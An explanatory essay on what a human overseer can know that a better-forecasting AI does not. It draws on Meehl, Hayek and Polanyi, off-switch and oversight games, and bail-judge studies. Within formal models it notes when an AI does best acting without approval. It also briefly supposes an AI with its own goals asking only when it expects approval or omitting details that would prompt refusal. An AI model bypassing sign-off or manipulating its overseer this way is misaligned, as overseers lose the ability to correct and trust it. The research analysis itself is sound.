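# What a human overseer can know that an AI with better foresight does not

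## Foresight and facts: what an overseer might still know

People often oversee an AI system through an approval step, in which the system proposes an action and a person, the overseer, must agree before the system carries it out. The overseer's decision to approve or refuse is called the sign-off. The approval step matters most for AI agents, programs that can run commands, send messages or change files as well as answer questions.

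One reason to ask a person is that they may foresee trouble the AI does not. That reason weakens as AI systems get better at prediction. If an AI forecasts yes-or-no outcomes more accurately than its overseer, it will be right more often than the overseer when the two disagree. An overseer who refuses every action that looks bad by their own forecast will then, on the whole, make matters worse.

But a forecast depends on facts as well as skill. Foresight here means skill at predicting what an action will lead to, given the facts one has. Private information is a fact that is relevant to the decision and that only one party knows. An AI with much better foresight than its overseer can still recommend the wrong action because it lacks a single fact that the overseer learned in a phone call.

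### The broken leg

The standard illustration comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians' judgement with simple formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a certain Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. An observer who knows this lowers the estimate to nearly zero.

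The table is accurate. Glotz goes to the cinema on nine Fridays in ten, and a better statistician with more years of data would still arrive at about 90%. The observer needs no talent for forecasting and only has to see the plaster cast. As Recht explains, a statistical rule sorts cases into groups that share the same recorded data, x, and the best prediction for everyone in a group depends only on how often the outcome y occurs in that group, the conditional probability P(y | x). The probability that Glotz goes to the cinema is 0.9 given that it is Friday, and close to 0 given that it is Friday and Glotz has a broken leg. Both numbers are correct, and calculating the first more skilfully would not produce the second.

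The same reasoning gives a way to detect private information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, consider emergency-room patients with identical health records. Any algorithm that reads only the record must give all of them the same score. A physician who can still tell the high-risk patients from the low-risk ones must be using information outside the record, such as how a patient looks.

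Meehl granted that a person may notice an unusual case such as the broken leg, but he insisted on counting how often the clinician's guesses are right. Once the clinician has made a definite guess, he argued, "we can check up on him actuarially". An observer who predicts that everyone with a limp will skip the cinema will do worse than the actuarial table. Formulas often beat experts on average, but Meehl's question, as Recht reconstructs it, assumes that both sides work from the same data. A comparison on those terms is good evidence about foresight, but much weaker evidence about an overseer who knows a fact that isn't in the data.

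Overseers can also mistake their own forecasts for facts. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill's 1952 reply to doctors who rejected statistics because each patient is unique. Hill pointed out that those doctors choose treatments by what they have seen happen before, "in only two or three cases or in a score". An overseer who refuses a deletion because the last one went badly is likewise doing statistics on a tiny sample, and the refusal adds very little if the AI has seen ten thousand deletions. But an overseer who says "The auditors are coming on Monday and will ask for this" adds a fact that the AI could not have learned from those deletions.

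### One request, four missing facts

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's computer systems asks the operations manager for permission to delete an old customer database. The agent has correctly found that no program has read the database for fourteen months, that storing it costs money, and that the old personal data in it would be a liability if stolen. Deleting the database could still be a mistake, for any of four reasons that the manager might know and the agent might not.

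- **Tacit local context.** After years beside the accounts staff, the manager has a feel for which "dead" systems people quietly go back to at the end of the year. This looks to her like one of them, though she could not say what gives her that impression.
- **An unrecorded commitment.** Last spring she promised a former customer, by telephone, that the company would keep his order history until his dispute with an insurer was over. Neither of them wrote it down.
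- **Her own intention.** She means to bring back a discontinued product and to write first to the people who used to buy it. She has not told anyone.
- **Another person's plan.** The finance director mentioned to her in the corridor that he hopes to sell the division, and a buyer will want its customer history.

All four would lead her to refuse, but some are less secure advantages than others. The customer also knows about the promise and may write in about it tomorrow. The finance director may have dropped the sale since they spoke, so her information could be out of date without her knowing it. Her intention looks like the safest of the four, since she is the only source for it. But people change their minds, and an observer with enough of their history can sometimes guess what they will do.

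### Local facts and tacit knowledge

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) used dispersed knowledge of this kind to argue against central economic planning, the idea that one authority could direct a whole economy if it had enough experts. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but they would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a machine is standing idle, that a surplus stock could cover an interruption in supplies, or that a tramp steamer is about to sail half empty. Almost everyone knows some facts like these that others don't, and in Hayek's view others can benefit from them only if they leave the decision to the person who has the facts or make it with that person's active cooperation. He gave two reasons why a central authority can't simply collect these facts. Statistics lump together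 items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Circumstances also keep changing, so a plant runs on arrangements made each day in the light of things nobody knew the day before. Hayek therefore preferred to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", but he thought this man also needs to know how his decision fits into the wider economy. His solution was the price system, in which users of tin can economise on it when it becomes more expensive without knowing why the price rose.

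Knowledge can also stay with one person because that person cannot put it into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, starts *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His article *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) gives examples. People can recognise a face among a million but usually cannot say how. A cyclist stays upright by steering into a curve on the side towards which the bicycle is tipping, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Few cyclists know this rule, and memorising it does not help anyone to ride. Polanyi argues that we attend from many clues to the whole they make up. If we turn our attention back to the clues, we lose hold of the whole, as a pianist seizes up when he thinks about his fingers. Polanyi also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus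 and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked.

An overseer can often tell an AI local facts, but often cannot put tacit knowledge into words. "I promised Mr Lindqvist we would keep his records" is one sentence. Such facts are hard to pass on because there are so many of them, they change quickly, and nobody knows which will matter until a particular decision comes up. Part of Hayek's argument is weaker against a modern AI than against a planning board in 1945, because his central authority had to work from statistics, while a system that reads ordinary sentences can take in the promise to Mr Lindqvist as it stands. His point about constant change is weakened less, since the AI has to keep receiving such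 sentences every day.

An overseer cannot pass on tacit knowledge by stating it, but an AI may still be able to acquire it. In Polanyi's examples, students of medicine and geology learn to identify diseases and rocks from a teacher who cannot state the rule, by looking at specimens until they see it for themselves. An AI with a long record of an overseer's approvals and refusals is in roughly the same position. The manager with a bad feeling about the database can also say no without giving her grounds, much as the subjects in the shock experiment revealed by their reactions what they could not report. However, neither she nor the AI can easily check whether her feeling reflects a decisive fact or a minor one. Much of what people describe as tacit is merely unsaid, and they can state it readily when someone asks the right question.

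### What a missing fact is worth

Many facts that an overseer has and an AI lacks make no difference to anything. Decision theorists measure the difference a fact makes by its value of information: the expected payoff of deciding after learning the fact, minus the expected payoff of deciding before. Writing a for the action, s for the unknown state of affairs and u(a, s) for the payoff, and letting E stand for the average over what s might turn out to be,

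value of information = E[ maxₐ u(a, s) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, s) ].

In the left-hand term, the decider sees s and then picks the best action for it, whereas in the right-hand term the decider has to pick one action for every possible s.

Suppose deleting the database saves €10,000 if nobody needs the data and loses €200,000 if somebody does, while keeping it has a payoff of zero. The AI correctly estimates a 2% chance that somebody needs the data, so two in a hundred databases like this one turn out to matter. Deleting straight away has an expected payoff of 0.98 × €10,000 − 0.02 × €200,000, or €5,800. Because this is more than zero, a perfect forecaster recommends deletion, and in two cases out of a hundred it destroys something the company needed. If the AI could first find out whether anybody needs the data, it would delete only in the 98 harmless cases, for an expected payoff of €9,800. Knowing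 that fact is therefore worth €4,000, the difference between the two payoffs.

If the manager would know about only half of the cases in which somebody needs the data, consulting her is worth €2,000 instead of €4,000. If the AI estimated the risk at 5%, it would keep the database unless it learned more. Knowing for certain whether somebody needs the data would then be worth €9,500, because the AI starts close to the point of indifference and the answer could easily change its decision. If a colleague would merely find the old data handy, and deleting it would still save €3,000 on balance, deletion would be right either way. Knowing about the colleague would therefore be worth nothing, even if only the manager knew.

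The formula also overrates the overseer, because it assumes that whoever learns the fact then acts on it correctly. It leaves out the time it takes to ask, too. Deference means that the AI waits for the overseer's decision instead of acting on its own judgement. Here it secures the €4,000 only if the manager remembers the promise, connects it with this database and refuses for that reason rather than a bad one.

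### Four questions to put to every case

Anyone who claims that the human knows something useful has to answer four questions. Does the AI lack the fact? Can the human use it when deciding? Could the human simply tell the AI? How soon would the AI find out anyway?

People tend to judge whether an AI lacks a fact by habit, based on what computers used to be able to read. Recht notes that when Meehl looked back on his book in 1986, machines could barely recognise printed characters, whereas language models now process detailed health records. The promise to Mr Lindqvist is private if it was only spoken. If the manager later mentioned it in an email that the agent can search, she no longer knows something the agent can't find out, whether or not she realises it.

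An overseer can know a fact and still fail to use it. The request on the manager's screen may name a server and a table but not Mr Lindqvist, and it may be the fortieth request of the afternoon. She would recall the promise if someone asked her about it. It is an empirical question whether she would think of it in the ten seconds she spends on the sign-off, and whether she would then give it the right weight.

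If she could tell the AI what she knows, the argument for her sign-off would change. A standing instruction to keep Mr Lindqvist's records would protect them just as well as her refusal, even while she was on holiday. But she cannot write out in advance everything she knows that might one day matter. The request for approval is useful partly because it reminds her which fact has become relevant. She also knows things she could tell the AI but should not, such as the finance director's hope of selling the division, which he told her in confidence.

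How soon the AI would find out depends on its situational knowledge, that is, its knowledge of the particular people, place, history and arrangements it is acting among. An agent in its first week has almost none. After a year with access to the company's mail and calendars, it may have noticed the finance director's meetings with a prospective buyer before the manager heard about them. But new promises and plans keep giving the overseer new private facts, so the overseer's advantage shrinks only if the AI learns such facts faster than they arise. For any one decision, the AI also has to learn the relevant fact before it acts. It will learn all it needs to know about the promise from Mr Lindqvist's letter asking after his records, but the letter has to arrive before the records are deleted.

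## The file deletion game: when one fact held by the human should change what the AI does

Several researchers have modeled the approval step as small mathematical games, in which one can calculate exactly when an AI gains by waiting for its overseer. The games leave out almost everything about a real workplace, but they separate the value of the overseer's fact from the value of letting her make the decision, which are easy to confuse.

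### Why waiting costs the robot nothing

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it proposes and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action's payoff to the human, U, may be positive or negative, and switching off has a payoff of zero. The human knows U because it depends on her own preferences. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, but its goal is to maximize her payoff.

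Without the human, the robot earns the better of acting and switching off, which is max(E[U], 0). Suppose the human is rational, in the sense that she allows the action exactly when U is at least zero. Waiting then earns E[max(U, 0)], and the robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 ).

This is the value of information from the previous section, with two actions to choose between. If the robot believes that its action is worth +10 with probability 90% and −20 with probability 10%, acting at once has an expected payoff of 7. Waiting has an expected payoff of 9, because the human stops the action in the bad cases, so Δ, the gain from waiting, is 2. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good gains only 0.2. But Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

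The argument works because the human's answer depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random a fifth of the time, a robot that exposed itself to the lightning would lose a fifth of its expected payoff.

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the 90% example, waiting for her answer is then worth 9 − 11e, which is better than acting at once only if she is wrong less than about 18% of the time. When the robot is 99% sure, that threshold falls to about 2%. The more accurately and confidently a robot can predict what the human wants, the fewer mistakes she can make before waiting for her answer becomes worse than acting at once.

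Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case in which the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[ π′(U) ] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she reverses the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her approval rises steeply with the payoff. The second is what the robot would lose if her reversals were random. A robot with better predictions has a smaller σ², which shrinks the first term. The paper's example of a human who should not make the decision is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has good information about what it should do and the child does not, so it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach.

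The same pattern appears in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where the human sends the robot a message about her preferences and the robot uses it to estimate her payoffs. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

The human's knowledge in this game resembles the manager's unspoken plan to bring back a discontinued product. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that facts about the world can matter in the same way. Even a robot that knew the human's preferences perfectly might lack "some key datum" that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. Their model doesn't include such cases. It also assumes the human knows everything the robot knows, which is rarely true of someone overseeing a capable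 AI.

### Two facts, one on each side

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. In their file deletion game, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Another program writes the code for the job. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. The AI inspects the code and so knows its type, but the human does not. The AI can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or drop the task for a payoff of zero. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

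| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, but legacy code on a version 2.0 computer only fails to delete the files. Success is worth more on version 2.0 because that version runs faster.

The four combinations are equally likely, so an arrangement's expected payoff is the average of its four payoffs. Garber and colleagues calculate this average for the two arrangements in which the AI asks. The other two rows can be calculated from the same payoffs.

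| Arrangement | 1.0, legacy | 1.0, modern | 2.0, legacy | 2.0, modern | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | +3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| AI always asks | 0 | 0 | −1 | +5 | 1 |
| AI runs legacy code, asks about modern code | +3 | 0 | −1 | +5 | 1.75 |
| Human tells the AI the version, AI decides | +3 | 0 | 0 | +5 | 2 |

When the AI decides alone and has legacy code, it runs the code because the expected payoff is +1, the average of +3 and −1. With modern code, the possible payoffs of −5 and +5 average to zero, so the AI may as well drop the task. The AI knows every payoff and probability in the game, and the only fact it lacks is the version number.

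If the AI always asks, the human receives a request to run some code without learning what kind it is. On version 1.0 she averages +3 and −5, gets −1, and refuses. On version 2.0 she averages −1 and +5, gets +2, and approves. She prevents every crash, and the expected payoff doubles. But with legacy code her answer is wrong every time, even though she is perfectly rational given what she knows. She refuses it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking her about legacy code is worth −0.5 on average, while running it without asking is worth +1.

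Without talking, the two do best when the AI runs legacy code straight away and asks only about modern code. Garber and colleagues show that this earns 1.75, more than any other pair of policies. So an AI that shares the human's goals sometimes does best to act without her approval, even when she is perfectly rational, which could not happen in the original off-switch game.

Knowing the version number helps the AI much more with modern code than with legacy code. It raises the expected payoff from 0 to 2.5 with modern code, where the AI starts out exactly indifferent, but only from 1 to 1.5 with legacy code. Asking for her sign-off gives the AI the full gain of 2.5 in the modern case, where her yes or no is equivalent to telling it the version. In the legacy case the AI does better not to ask, so the sign-off provides none of the 0.5 gain.

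### When a report can replace the sign-off

The strategy in the last row of the table earns the most. In it, the human says "1.0" or "2.0", and the AI decides what to do without her approval.

Garber and colleagues prove that this holds far beyond the file deletion game, using the idea of a redundant observation. Write S for the true situation, and O_H and O_A for what the human and the AI observe. The human's observation is redundant if

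P(S | O_A, O_H) = P(S | O_A),

in other words, if it adds nothing about the situation for someone who already knows what the AI has observed. The AI's observation is redundant if the reverse holds. When the AI's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always waits for the human. When the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits. The better-informed side can take the decision alone because the other side could not have corrected any mistake it makes.

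This holds even if neither side knows the whole situation, and regardless of how many facts each side has. The manager's spoken promise to Mr Lindqvist is not redundant, however many files the AI has read, but her memory of an installation log is redundant if the AI has read the log too. In the original off-switch game, only the robot's observations are redundant, which is why the robot can always wait. In the file deletion game, neither side's observation is redundant, so each has a part in the decision.

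Once the human has told the AI everything she observed, she no longer knows anything the AI doesn't. So if she has a distinct message for each thing she might have observed, and sending messages doesn't reduce the payoff, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI never waits for her. Two messages are enough in the file deletion game.

The human's private information is therefore a good reason for her to report it, but doesn't by itself justify giving her a veto. Suppose the AI always asked but treated her answer only as evidence. It could infer from a refusal that the computer runs version 1.0, then run legacy code and earn the full 2. A binding refusal would prevent this. She benefits from a veto only when she can't communicate the fact another way, or can't do so in time.

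The theorem is symmetrical, though, so if the AI can report everything it observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits. If it asked "May I run this modern code?" instead of "May I run this code?", they would also earn 2, with the human deciding every time. The model gives no reason to prefer either arrangement, but in practice it probably matters how much each side would have to say. In the file deletion game, both reports are one word long. But an AI that has read a whole codebase and foresees consequences its overseer can't would have to tell her a great deal, and she would have to understand it, while she could still report the version number in one word.

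An overseer who can report only part of what she knows, as is nearly always true of real overseers, may have to be asked more often than one who can report nothing. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the human holds one of four facts and the AI sees one of five kinds of case. When she can send no message, the AI asks about only one kind of case and drops the other four, because if it asked about those, she would sometimes approve an action that reduces the payoff by 30. When she can send one of two messages, she can tell the AI which pair of facts includes hers, but not which of the two it is. This makes further questions safe, so the AI asks about two more kinds of case, depending on her message, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.3.

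### A better-informed human and fewer questions

An AI does not always ask more often as its overseer learns more. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the file deletion game that has three equally likely operating system versions. The AI's code is equally likely to be type A, compatible with versions 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, compatible with versions 1.1 and 2.0. Again, only the AI knows the code type.

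| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 1, the four possible payoffs average −0.75, so she refuses. If it is a 2, she approves. The AI does best by asking about both types of code, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

Now suppose she sees the full number. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, but she now also approves on version 1.1, where the payoffs of −2 and +3 average +0.5. Approving there is right for code B, which raises the value of asking about it from 1 to 2, but wrong for code A, where the value of asking falls from 1 to 1/3. Running code A without asking is worth 2/3, so the AI does that and asks only about code B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3.

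The human knows strictly more than before, the payoff is higher, and the AI consults her half as often. So how often an AI waits for its overseer is a poor measure of how valuable her knowledge is. If she could tell the AI the full version number, the payoff would rise again, to 5/3, and the AI would not need to wait.

As an AI learns more about a situation, it may at first ask more questions, because it can pick out the cases in which an answer would help. Suppose an AI offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, and only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert. The fix helps novices however many bugs there are, but it helps experts only if there are many and otherwise does them more harm than good. An AI that can tell "few", "some" and "many" bugs apart goes ahead when there are many and asks in the other two cases. An AI that can't tell "some" from "many" asks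 only when there are few. It goes ahead in the other cases because the fix is then worth +0.5 on average even to an expert. This AI asks less often, and its average payoff is lower, 5/3 instead of 11/6. The reason to wait disappears altogether only when an AI has learned or can infer whatever the overseer would have told it.

When both sides play optimally, extra information for either of them never lowers the expected payoff. This guarantee requires the human to treat the AI's question as evidence. If the AI asks only about modern code, for example, she can infer from the question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores this evidence and decides from her own observation alone. They consider this a realistic model of limited reasoning, citing experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two ahead about each other.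 In the file deletion game, ignoring the question is harmless because she would give the same answers anyway. But they construct another game in which giving such a human more information lowers the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, because the extra detail makes her too cautious in a case where the question should have reassured her.

### The warehouse robot

A human who ignores what the AI's question implies can also be too trusting. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies this danger in a game where only the human knows her priorities and only the AI knows how good its proposal is. Tong takes the rules from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), where neither side has private information. The AI either goes ahead or asks, and the human either trusts it or steps in. She can step in only if the AI asks.

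In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to pull an item quickly from the top shelf of a loaded rack. Its cameras and force sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, but the floor operator cannot see this. She knows how much each outcome matters to her, but the robot does not. A toppled stack is worth −1000 to her, a dropped item −700, an ordinary pick 0, a fast but slightly misaligned pick +200, and a fast pick +500.

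With a damaged bracket, the stack topples 70% of the time and the item drops 20%, so the retrieval is worth 0.70 × (−1000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840 on average. With a sound bracket, the retrieval is fast and aligned 80% of the time and fast but misaligned 15%, so it is worth 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430 on average. In both cases, the remaining outcomes are ordinary picks.

The operator believes that there is a 30% chance of a hazard like this. Her estimate of the retrieval's value is therefore

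0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = +49.

Because the estimate is positive, she would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Each question takes time and attention worth 100, so a robot that expects this answer has no reason to ask. It carries out the retrieval, at an expected loss of 840. She knew exactly how bad a toppled stack would be and the robot knew that one was likely, so either could have prevented the accident by telling the other.

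The outcome changes if they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A question then raises the operator's probability of a hazard from 30% to 100% and lowers her estimate from +49 to −840, so she stops the retrieval. The robot still can't be sure that she will mind. In Tong's example, it assigns a 50% chance that she has the priorities above and a 50% chance that she would want the retrieval even with a damaged bracket. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that she has those priorities exceeds 100/840, about 12%. Averaged over all cases, including those with a sound bracket, the shared understanding is worth 0.30 × (0.50 × 840 − 100) = 96.

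The 12% threshold does not depend on how common hazards are. A robot that has found a hazard should still ask even if hazards occur one time in a hundred instead of three in ten. But an operator who ignores the meaning of the question steps in only if she already thinks the probability of a hazard is above 430/1270, or about 34%. Tong describes the gap between the two rules as what is lost when communication isn't credible.

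The question also loses its meaning if the robot asks too often. If the robot asked before every retrieval, the operator's estimate would stay at +49 each time, and she would approve each request at a loss of 100. Many approval systems for AI agents put overseers in roughly this position because they request sign-off for every action of a certain kind, whether or not the agent has found anything wrong. Tong proposes making questions credible, or rare enough to be informative.

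Two features of the game make the accident harder to avoid than it would often be in practice. The robot's question carries no content, so the robot can't say "The bracket has partly collapsed", which would warn the operator even if they hadn't agreed on what questions mean. The robot also can't cancel its own proposal. If it could, and the operator had told it beforehand that she would never risk a toppled stack, it could have dropped the retrieval without asking for her sign-off.

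The operator can learn from experience what she did not learn from the question. With a damaged bracket, nine in ten retrievals end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, and neither ever happens with a sound bracket. She would very soon learn that there was a problem, but probably from an accident. Tong also considers an operator who ignores a question when she first receives it but takes it into account from the next round on. The robot may then do better to ask, even though it knows she will approve this time, because the question helps in later rounds. The best policy over many rounds remains an open problem.

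### Shared goals, rational humans and free questions

All three games give the human and the AI the same payoff, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. The AI can believe the reported version number, and the operator can believe the robot's warning. An AI with goals of its own might ask only when it expected approval, or leave out the detail that would have led to a refusal. The argument that a report can replace a sign-off would then fail, because that argument holds only if the AI uses the report as the human would wish. In discussing their own results, Garber and colleagues also caution that a model's payoff may leave out some of what a person cares about, so an AI that maximises it by acting without approval may not be serving her.

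The results about optimal play also assume that each side knows the structure of the game and can work out the best pair of policies. Finding that pair takes a few lines of arithmetic in the file deletion game, but Garber and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They also leave open how often situations like their more surprising examples occur in practice.

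In the first two games, questions are free and there is only one decision. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines what happens to the original off-switch result without these assumptions. If there are later rounds, a robot that lets the human switch it off also gives up what it could have learned and done in them. If asking lowers the payoff, waiting is worthwhile only when the expected gain exceeds that loss, and a fairly confident robot will stop asking. The AI in the file deletion game has more reason to ask, because the human's answer about modern code is worth 2.5. It should ask whenever asking lowers the payoff by less than that. A report may still be more efficient, since she only has to state the version again when she upgrades, whereas the AI has to ask each time it receives modern code.

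The assumption that the human is rational matters less in the file deletion game than in the original one. If she answers wrongly about modern code with probability e, asking her has an expected payoff of 2.5 − 5e, while the AI can get at most zero without her, so asking helps as long as she is right more than half the time. By comparison, the robot that was 99% sure of its action could tolerate an error rate of only 2%. An overseer who often makes mistakes can still be worth asking if she knows a fact the decision depends on and the AI has no good guess of its own.

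## Bail judges and emergency doctors who overrule a score

In the games, the researchers chose which facts the human had. Nobody has a full list of what a real judge or doctor knows, so researchers have to infer private information from how decisions turn out. The most revealing decisions are overrides, where a person rejects an algorithm's recommendation. If people override because they have noticed something like Meehl's broken leg, their decisions should usually turn out better than the recommendations they rejected.

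### Bail in one American city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decide whether arrested people await trial at home or in jail. By law, these judges may consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The algorithm predicts the same risk, so the judges and the algorithm officially share a goal, as in the games.

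The algorithm adds up points for items such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions and pending charges, and converts the totals into risk scores from 1 to 6. It recommends jail for the about 16% of defendants with the highest score for new crimes, and release for everyone else. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

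Judges in this city generally made up their minds before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing took place by video link and usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. The report contained much that the score left out, including a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and telephone number, and sometimes an officer's note about mental illness or a threat to a witness. Most of the judges' private information therefore came from the report rather than from seeing the defendant, and the algorithm lacked it only because the score's designers had not used it.

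### Estimating what jailed defendants would have done

A strict judge can look more skilled than she is. If she jails more people than the algorithm would, the people she releases will probably cause less trouble even if she knows nothing special. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the city had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They calculate

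ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate),

where M is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but draws the line somewhere else, has a ΔM of zero. If she has private information and uses it well, her ΔM is negative.

Some defendants whom the algorithm would have released were kept in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimate this using the court's rota, which matches judges to cases more or less at random within a shift, so that different judges see similar defendants. They look only at defendants with scores below some cutoff. For example, if judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%, then extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 14% for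 the whole group, including those who stayed in jail. Repeating this for many cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate the judges chose.

The result depends heavily on this extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about the jailed defendants. The extrapolation seems fairly safe, though, because many judges released nearly all the low-scoring defendants, so the lines do not have to extend far.

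### Overrides that did worse than chance

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it (standard error about 6 percentage points), and that 69% would have had less misconduct if they had released the same number of defendants at random, although the standard error here is 14 points. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the estimated rate for all defendants is 14.7%. If that estimate is right, the defendants they jailed were, on average, less likely to commit misconduct than those they released.

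The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between judges. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after they allowed for statistical noise. Neither years of experience nor the frequency of overrides predicted which judges did well. Judges who had had a career in the police were less likely to be among the better ones, and no other characteristic predicted performance.

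Weighting each kind of misconduct by its harm to society barely changes the result, since 91% of judges still do worse than the algorithm. So judges don't seem to have done worse because they accepted more missed court dates to prevent the most serious crimes. The less accurate judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, because the more accurate judges tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

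In an earlier simulation, published in 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues used a more sophisticated model trained on New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. The model used only data that the judges also had, yet its predictions could support substantially better release decisions than the judges made alone, which is evidence of better foresight. Angelova and colleagues built a model of this type for the city they studied, using the inputs of the existing score. It lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points on average and raised the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm from 90% to 95%. The model may therefore have outperformed about half of the judges who had beaten the simpler score, although the standard errors are too large to be sure.

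The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, as Courthouse News reports in *can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This doesn't conflict with the 90% figure, because the 20% is a minimum and concerns errors in using recorded characteristics.

### What the better judges used

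Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups to find out why some did better. The data are too noisy to grade individual judges reliably, so the better group contains every judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of matching or beating the algorithm. The better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above it.

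The better judges and the others overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts that go into the score. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only those facts. The two models' decisions would have led to almost the same amount of misconduct, but the better judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the others did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from something outside the score's inputs, which helped the better judges and misled the others.

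Some of it was in the written report. The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people without a telephone number or with an out-of-state address, though these were weak predictors of misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people about whom an officer had noted an aggravating factor, though both predicted it. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

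The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate did not change detectably. The weaker judges' extra caution seems to have achieved little, since misconduct among released defendants did not fall noticeably.

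How the better judges beat the algorithm remains partly unexplained. When Angelova and colleagues added the items from the written report to the imitation of the better judges, it improved only slightly, and the estimates are imprecise. The rest of the advantage could come from details of the charges that the researchers did not code, from combinations of facts, or from an impression the judges could not put into words. Some of it might also come from the conditions the judges set for release. At the same risk score, the better judges were 9 percentage points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to require supervision. If those conditions prevented misconduct, they improved the judges' results whether or not the judges predicted anything better.

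### Swapping decisions between matching patients

The bail study measures together whether judges have useful information and whether they use it well. A judge who knows something important but overreacts to the news may fall in the bottom 90%. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that detects useful information even in someone whose decisions are poor overall.

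They applied it to emergency-room doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Unlike the bail judges, these doctors examine and question their patients. The algorithm is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that runs from 0 to 23. It uses nine features: two blood measurements, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, has liver disease, has black stools, or fainted with the bleed. It does not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse. The patient's record may not contain that information, but the doctor can ask.

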